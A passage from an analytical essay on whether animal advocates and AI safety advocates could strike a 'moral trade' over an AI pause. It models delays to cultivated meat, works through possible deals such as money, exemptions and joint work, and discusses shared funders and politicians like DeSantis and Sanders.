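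His argument is a problem for animal advocates who rely only on the usual case for delay, but it weakens their other reasons less. Someone who fears that AI will lock in indifference to animals isn't favouring humans, and would be just as worried about a civilisation of AIs that was indifferent to animals.

### How small an improvement would pay for the delay

Under the earlier assumptions, the expected cost of a two-year pause is the 0.9-year delay times a 32% chance of displacement, or 0.288 years of farming at today's scale. Now suppose that the difference between a good and a bad long-run outcome for animals is worth 1,000 years of present farming. The pause breaks even if it raises the chance of the good outcome by

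0.288 / 1,000 = 0.000288

or about 0.03 percentage points, which is roughly one chance in 3,500. If the difference were worth only 100 years of farming, the pause would need to add 0.3 points.

A pause could pass this test on Dickens's estimates. He thinks there is a 15% chance that today's alignment methods will work, and that a deep solution would raise animals' chance of a good outcome from 50% to 80%. Finding the deep solution in time would therefore add 0.15 × 30, or 4.5 percentage points, to animals' overall chance of a good outcome. A two-year pause would break even if it had a 1 in 150 chance of making that difference, before counting any reduction in extinction risk.

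But the calculation is just as sensitive to harm. A pause that lowered the chance of a good outcome by 0.03 points, perhaps by putting a worse developer in the lead, would double its cost to animals. Suppose a pause will change the chance by one point, but nobody knows in which direction. If q is the probability that the change is an improvement, the expected benefit in years of present farming is

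(2q − 1) × 0.01 × 1,000 − 0.288

| Probability that the pause improves the odds | Expected effect for animals |
|---|---|
| 45% | Loss of 1.3 years |
| 48% | Loss of 0.7 years |
| 50% | Loss of 0.3 years |
| 52% | Gain of 0.1 years |
| 55% | Gain of 0.7 years |

The break-even point is about 51.4%. At exactly 50%, the possible long-run effects cancel out and the delay to cultivated meat decides the matter, so the argument against a pause wins. At 52%, it loses. (Tomasik's 52% answers a different question, about human control of AGI, but it shows how close to even an informed guess can be.)

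The disagreement would remain even if the stakes were higher. If the long-run outcome were worth a million years of farming, the delay would hardly matter, and the choice would depend almost entirely on whether q was above or below 50%. Dickens's views imply that it is above, Belrose expects a pause to backfire, and Buhler thinks nobody has good grounds for picking a number. For someone who can say only that q lies between 45% and 55%, the result ranges from a loss of 1.3 years to a gain of 0.7 years, so they have to choose on other grounds.

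## Whether the two movements can strike a deal

An animal advocate who thinks a pause would do farmed animals some harm might still support one in return for help. Safety advocates could offer money, an exemption for food research, access to AI models, or joint work on how AI systems treat animals. Money for open data looks like the easiest offer. Nobody appears to have proposed such a deal, though one animal campaigner has suggested a related trade.

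### Trading across moral views

In *Moral Trade*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2015) defines moral trade as any trade made possible by differences in the parties' moral views. In his main example, Victoria is a vegetarian because of the suffering of farmed animals. Paul gives a tenth of his income to fight global poverty but doesn't think animals matter morally. Victoria agrees to give 1% of her income to the poor if Paul stops eating meat. Each makes a small sacrifice in return for a larger gain for the cause they care about most.

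A trade like this works only if both parties prefer it to what they would do without a deal. Each must also trust that the other will keep the promise (factual trust) and wouldn't have done the same thing anyway (counterfactual trust). If Paul was already about to give up meat, for example, Victoria's money does nothing for animals.

In another of Ord's examples, two colleagues plan to give $1,000 each to opposite sides of a fight over gun control, but agree to send both gifts to Oxfam instead. Pause advocates and animal advocates can't make the same kind of deal, because no animal organisation appears to campaign against a pause. Animal groups are silent on the issue by default, so they can offer active support instead.

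Much of the disagreement is also about facts, such as how much AI will help cultivated meat. Ord doesn't think this prevents a trade. He notes that many people buy and sell shares only because they disagree about what the shares will be worth.

### A bargain in numbers

Suppose safety donors have $50 million that they could spend on their own work or give to alternative proteins. Each side scores the outcomes in its own units, with invented numbers:

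| Outcome | Safety advocates | Animal advocates |
|---|---|---|
| A pause happens | +10 | −3 |
| The $50 million goes to alternative proteins | −2 | +5 |
| Both | +8 | +2 |

Both sides prefer the outcome in the last row to no pause and no gift. This conclusion doesn't require comparing the safety advocates' 8 with the animal advocates' 2, which are in different units.

Animal advocates can't deliver a pause, however. Suppose their support would raise the chance of one by a single percentage point. That is worth 0.1 to safety advocates, who value $50 million at 2 and so would pay up to $2.5 million for it. Animal advocates lose 0.03. They value $50 million at 5, so $0.3 million would make up for the loss. Any price between $0.3 million and $2.5 million leaves both sides better off. At $1 million, safety advocates come out ahead by the equivalent of $1.5 million and animal advocates by $0.7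 million. (This assumes that each extra dollar is worth as much as the last.)

Both limits shrink in proportion to the animal groups' effect on the chance of a pause. If they could raise that chance by only a tenth of a percentage point, the range would be $30,000 to $250,000, and legal fees and staff time could use up much of the gain.

The older post that compared charities implies a higher minimum price, because on its assumptions, making up for the delay from a two-year pause would take €90 million. One percent of that is €0.9 million, or roughly $1 million, which is well within what safety advocates would pay. The deal fails if animal advocates rate a pause at −25 or worse, because their minimum price then reaches $2.5 million. Animal advocates who share Dickens's view that a pause would be good for animals need no payment.

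### An exemption for food research

PauseAI and MIRI could add an exemption for food and protein research to their proposals at any time, but only governments could make it binding. The possible exception for medical technology in MIRI's draft treaty is a partial precedent, and a drafter would only have to add food to it.

For narrow models, this would require safety advocates to give up little beyond the inspectors' time. It would also recover little of the lost time, because none of the main proposals would stop most of the tools with measured results.

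An exemption for general research agents would recover much more. Suppose inspectors let food laboratories use such agents under supervision, and research during the pause then ran 1.9 times as fast as without AI instead of 1.2 times. The delay from a two-year pause would fall from about eleven months to three. But this is the kind of system that pause advocates most want to stop. If the exemption made the pause 12% less protective, they would lose 1.2 of the invented units, which is also the value they place on $30 million. That sum would fully compensate animal advocates for a pause that was certain to happen. If supervised agents would weaken the pause by more than 12%, pause advocates would do better to refuse the exemption and pay the $30 million.

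Other industries would ask for exemptions too. Drug companies could point to patients who will die without new treatments, and a government that had already exempted alternative proteins would find it hard to refuse them.

### Money for data and for campaigns against bans

A gift needs only a donor and a recipient, so the two movements don't have to agree on anything. For funders who think cultivated meat is promising, Rethink Priorities recommends preventing further bans, paying for open data and AI tools, and measuring what people buy and whether it displaces ordinary meat.

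Fifty million dollars would make a large difference, since it is about two thirds of what investors put into cultivated meat companies in 2025. A deal for one percentage point would be worth at most $2.5 million, less than the $4.25 million that Pythag Tech raised in October to expand its private system.

Open data could recover some of the lost time, because a shortage of it is one reason companies use so little of the AI they already have. Suppose planning and analysis make up 60% of the research, as in the earlier example, and better data let existing AI speed them up by a factor of 3 instead of 1.5. A two-year pause would then cause a delay of about six months instead of about eleven. There is a precedent for this kind of sharing. In 2025, the Good Food Institute acquired cattle cell lines that SCiFi Foods had engineered to grow while floating freely in liquid, and Tufts University now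 distributes them through its open cell bank. According to Rethink Priorities, cattle cells that grow this way had never been publicly available before.

Campaigns against bans would not make up for slower research, but they could shorten the delay that bans cause. Rethink Priorities thinks AI currently helps least with hostile politicians and consumers, so a pause would do little to hinder this work. It also expects institutions and buyers to become the main constraint if AI fulfils its promise in the laboratory. *TAI-driven clean meat won't solve the problem* guesses that work on barriers such as bans is among the most important things the animal movement could do now. *How should we adapt animal advocacy to near-term AGI?* gives a reason to start early. If regulatory barriers are already gone when AI makes alternative proteins practical, people (or the AIs advising them) are more likely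 to choose them over more intensive farming.

This deal would also be useful to animal advocates if no pause ever happens, but safety donors could then pay for years and get nothing.

### Computing power and model access

Safety advocates mostly don't own the computers or the models, so AI companies or governments would have to agree to any deal that gives food scientists access to them. A treaty such as MIRI's draft could help by putting most advanced chips in monitored facilities, where governments could reserve some for food scientists using existing models.

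Computing power alone would not achieve much, since the Davis researchers found their serum-free media with a desktop workstation. Access to strong general models is more valuable, partly because a small company could then use specialised tools without hiring a specialist. The closest precedent is OpenAI's experiment with Ginkgo, which required a robotic laboratory and six months of experiments as well as GPT-5. A company that gave food researchers a model but no laboratory would be leaving out the more expensive part.

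Unlike the other offers, reserved access could offset the advantage that conventional meat producers have in data and money. A company could give alternative protein researchers free access to an unreleased model and give meat producers none. The company would probably face complaints from farm-state politicians. Safety advocates would worry that each additional laboratory with access is another place from which someone could misuse the model.

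### Joint work on how AI treats animals

This is the only one of the four that anyone seems to have proposed as a trade. During the EA Forum's debate week in March 2026, an animal campaigner suggested that animal groups use their experience of pressuring large companies to win stronger safety commitments from AI developers. In return, alignment researchers would give animals due consideration in their work, for example by making a meaningful share of the questions in tests of harmful AI behaviour about animals. The campaigner said many people in AI safety had made similar suggestions. A reader liked the idea and asked for a post exploring it.

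Under the proposal, animal groups would campaign for safety commitments, which could fall far short of a pause. The proposal also names no organisations that would make the trade and includes no way to check whether either side had kept its word.

The people who could agree to a deal are researchers at AI companies and the groups that write the tests. Adding questions about animals to a test takes few resources, but it could cause larger political problems. Beth Barnes of METR, which tests AI models for dangerous abilities, warned the campaigner that if AI companies came under pressure to train models on particular moral views, every other interest group could make its own demands, and many of them have more power than animal advocates. *Animal advocates should respond to transformative AI maybe arriving soon* adds that clumsy efforts could alienate the researchers whom advocates need, or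 produce models so insistent about animals that the public turns against them. *Bringing about animal-inclusive AI* presents a more hopeful view of whether the two communities can reinforce each other's work, though it also predicts complex trade-offs.

Claude's constitution already mentions animal welfare, which is a small precedent, though its effect is uncertain. The campaigner at first credited that line for Claude's better scores on a test of harm to animals, but withdrew the claim after further research and now thinks the more likely cause is Anthropic's general approach of training models to have good values.

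Joint work would not bring cultivated meat any sooner, but it could still compensate for the delay because its possible long-run effects are so large. With a 32% chance that cultivated meat replaces farming, the 0.9-year delay from a two-year pause would add an expected 0.29 years or so of present farming. If the difference between a good and a bad future for animals is worth 1,000 years of farming, joint work would make up for the delay by raising the chance of the good future by about 0.03 percentage points. Nobody could measure such a small change, so animal advocates would have to take it on trust.

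### Keeping both sides to the deal

Nobody can make a deal on behalf of either movement. PauseAI can't commit MIRI to anything, and an animal charity can't commit its own volunteers, let alone other charities. Any deal would therefore have to be between particular donors and organisations. That creates a free-rider problem, because every safety donor would benefit from a higher chance of a pause but would prefer someone else to pay for it.

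Support is also hard to verify. A donor can see whether a charity has signed a statement, but not whether its staff mention the pause when they meet legislators. Ord suggests letting the parties check on each other and end the deal if either one stops cooperating. For example, a donor could pay $1 million in four yearly instalments and withhold the last three if the charity did nothing after the first. The parties could also put money in escrow, where a third party holds it and a side that breaks the deal forfeits it.

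These methods don't help with counterfactual trust, which Ord considers a big problem for moral trade. If safety donors think there is an even chance that a charity would have backed a pause without being paid, they would pay at most $1.25 million for the extra percentage point. If the charity thinks there is an even chance that the donors would have funded alternative proteins anyway, its minimum doubles to $0.6 million. A bargain is still possible, but the range of acceptable prices shrinks from $2.2 million to $0.65 million.

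Donors could avoid some of these problems by promising money to alternative proteins if a pause began, without asking anyone for anything in return. In the invented units, animal advocates lose 3 from a pause and value each $10 million for alternative proteins at 1, so any promise above $30 million would make them want a pause for their own reasons, and nobody would need to monitor their campaigning.

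The drawback is that the donors would also have to pay if a pause was coming anyway. If animal advocates raised the chance of a pause from 5% to 6%, the donors could promise up to about $42 million and still gain. If the advocates raised it from 20% to 21%, the donors could promise at most $12 million, which is too little to win anyone over. Such a promise therefore suits donors who think a pause is unlikely.

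Paying for support also rewards groups for withholding it. Suppose eight of ten animal groups would back a pause without payment and the other two want $1 million each. If donors pay the two, the other eight have a reason to claim that they have doubts too, and the total cost could rise from $2 million to $10 million. Ord recognises this danger and gives the example of someone who starts eating meat in the hope that others will pay him to stop. He doesn't expect it to make moral trade harmful overall, because people would stop making offers that did more harm than good. Donors could also pay for something that benefits every group, such as open data, so no group could gain more than the others by holding out.

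Finally, some people, such as Harris and Elmore, belong to both sides, and paying them for their support would waste money. They could still make a version of the trade on their own. Ord describes a man who wants to fly to Paris but worries about climate change, so he flies and pays to offset twice the carbon. Someone who backs a pause could similarly offset it by giving money to alternative proteins. At €90 million for a two-year pause, the offset would come to about €1,270 for each of the 71,000 people who have signed the *Statement on Superintelligence*. This requires no negotiation or trust, but it works only if the money speeds up the research as much as the older post assumed.

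### The money both movements depend on

The two causes already share a large funder, Coefficient Giving, which was called Open Philanthropy until late 2025. Bollard runs its farm animal programme, and its site, where he published *What could AI mean for animals?*, lists both farm animal welfare and risks from advanced AI among its focus areas. A foundation like this could make the trade within its own budget by giving more to alternative proteins whenever it funded work that might slow AI. That would avoid most of the problems of trust. But funding research on AI risk is different from funding a campaign for a pause, and a foundation that supports many approaches to AI safety may not want to be associated with such a campaign.

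Joint projects have already attracted shared funding. *Request for proposals for AI x Animals* thanks Coefficient Giving and the Navigation Fund. It took applications until 30 April 2026 for practical research aimed at advocates and funders, including work on opportunities in policy and alternative proteins.

Employees of AI companies are another likely source of money. MIT Technology Review reported in early 2026 that animal charities expect large gifts from them. *Animal advocates should respond to transformative AI maybe arriving soon* endorses a recommendation to raise money from donors who have invested in AI. Such gifts could discourage charities from supporting a pause, because a pause might lower the value of the shares that fund the gifts, and supporting one might offend the donors.

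Endorsing a pause would probably reduce donations only slightly through its effect on share values. Suppose a charity expects $5 million from AI company staff, and a pause would halve what they can give. If endorsing a pause made one more likely by one percentage point, the charity would lose an expected $25,000. Offending the donors is a greater risk. If the endorsement carried a 10% chance of losing the whole gift, the expected loss would be $500,000. The charity would then want at least $0.8 million for its support instead of $0.3 million.

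There seems to be no public case of a donor withdrawing a gift because an animal charity backed a pause, or of a charity saying it kept quiet to protect its funding. This is weak reassurance, since a charity that kept quiet for this reason would be unlikely to say so.

The indirect evidence is mixed. Harris advises animal groups to build up reserves partly so they can worry less about their funders' views, which suggests that those views do constrain them, though he is writing about changes of strategy in general. But his post also recommends PauseAI as an outlet for campaigners' skills and passes on the advice about donors who have invested in AI, without mentioning any conflict between the two. Some AI company staff may not object to a pause. Some took their jobs because they were worried about AI, and a donor who gives away a fortune to help chickens may hold unusual views on other subjects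 too.

### Politicians who oppose both technologies

Ron DeSantis, the governor of Florida, dislikes both cultivated meat and the idea of AI replacing people. When he signed Florida's ban on cultivated meat in 2024, he promised to "save our beef", according to *Governor DeSantis Signs Legislation to Keep Lab-Grown Meat Out of Florida* (2024), from the Florida Governor's Office. In March 2026 he made two remarks about AI that could have come from a pause campaigner. *DeSantis heightens push for AI rules as bill falters* (2026), from WLRN, quotes him as saying that nobody should be trying to create "technology that will supplant us as human beings" and that there needs to be "a way to pull the plug".

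DeSantis's bills are much milder than his language. The Washington Examiner's *DeSantis rolls out AI regulation proposal as Trump warns states to defer to authorities* describes protections against deepfakes and bans on AI therapy and on government use of Chinese AI tools. Greenberg Traurig's *Florida Gov. Ron DeSantis Announces Proposed Citizens Bill of Rights for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) explains that he also wanted to let local governments refuse large data centres and to spare residents from paying for them. None of this would stop a company from training a frontier model in another state. Pause advocates might place more value on his opposition to a ten-year federal moratorium on state AI laws, because his opposition would help keep stricter state laws possible.

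DeSantis's own party has not followed him. FlaglerLive reports that Florida's legislature passed rules on data centres and utility bills in 2026, but that the state House declined to take up his AI Bill of Rights because it preferred federal rules. DeSantis added the bill to a special session in April, and the House rejected it again, according to Axios' *Florida House snubs DeSantis again, punting AI and vaccine bills* (2026). The House had approved the ban on cultivated meat two years earlier, so even in Florida, legislators who oppose one technology don't reliably oppose the other. Turner (2026), in *Trump says he's the only 'guardrail' needed for AI data centers*, reports that DeSantis still wanted controls on AI in September, despite the president's post, but his second term ends in January 2027.

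Support for a pause also comes from the left. In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders announced a bill to ban superintelligence permanently and repeated his demand for a pause on advanced AI. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) calls him the first prominent American politician to propose an outright ban. A pause coalition therefore doesn't have to rely on opponents of cultivated meat, but it would probably need some of them to get a law through Congress.

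That makes campaigns against meat bans riskier for safety donors to fund than open data. Suppose a donor gives $1 million to such a campaign. The gift wins over animal groups, who raise the chance of a pause by one percentage point, but it angers a few conservative legislators, whose lost support lowers the chance by half a point. The net gain is then worth $1.25 million to the donor instead of $2.5 million. If losing the legislators lowers the chance by a full point, the donor has spent $1 million without making a pause more likely. Animal donors could fund the campaigns themselves and leave the open data to the safety donors.

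Animal advocates would have to decide whether they could work alongside politicians who banned cultivated meat, the product they are counting on. Legislators work with their opponents all the time, and Ord calls vote trading between them the best-known practical example of moral trade. A senator who wanted limits on AI might accept a labelling law for cultivated meat in place of a ban. Arizona has ended up with roughly that result, though AI seems to have had nothing to do with it.
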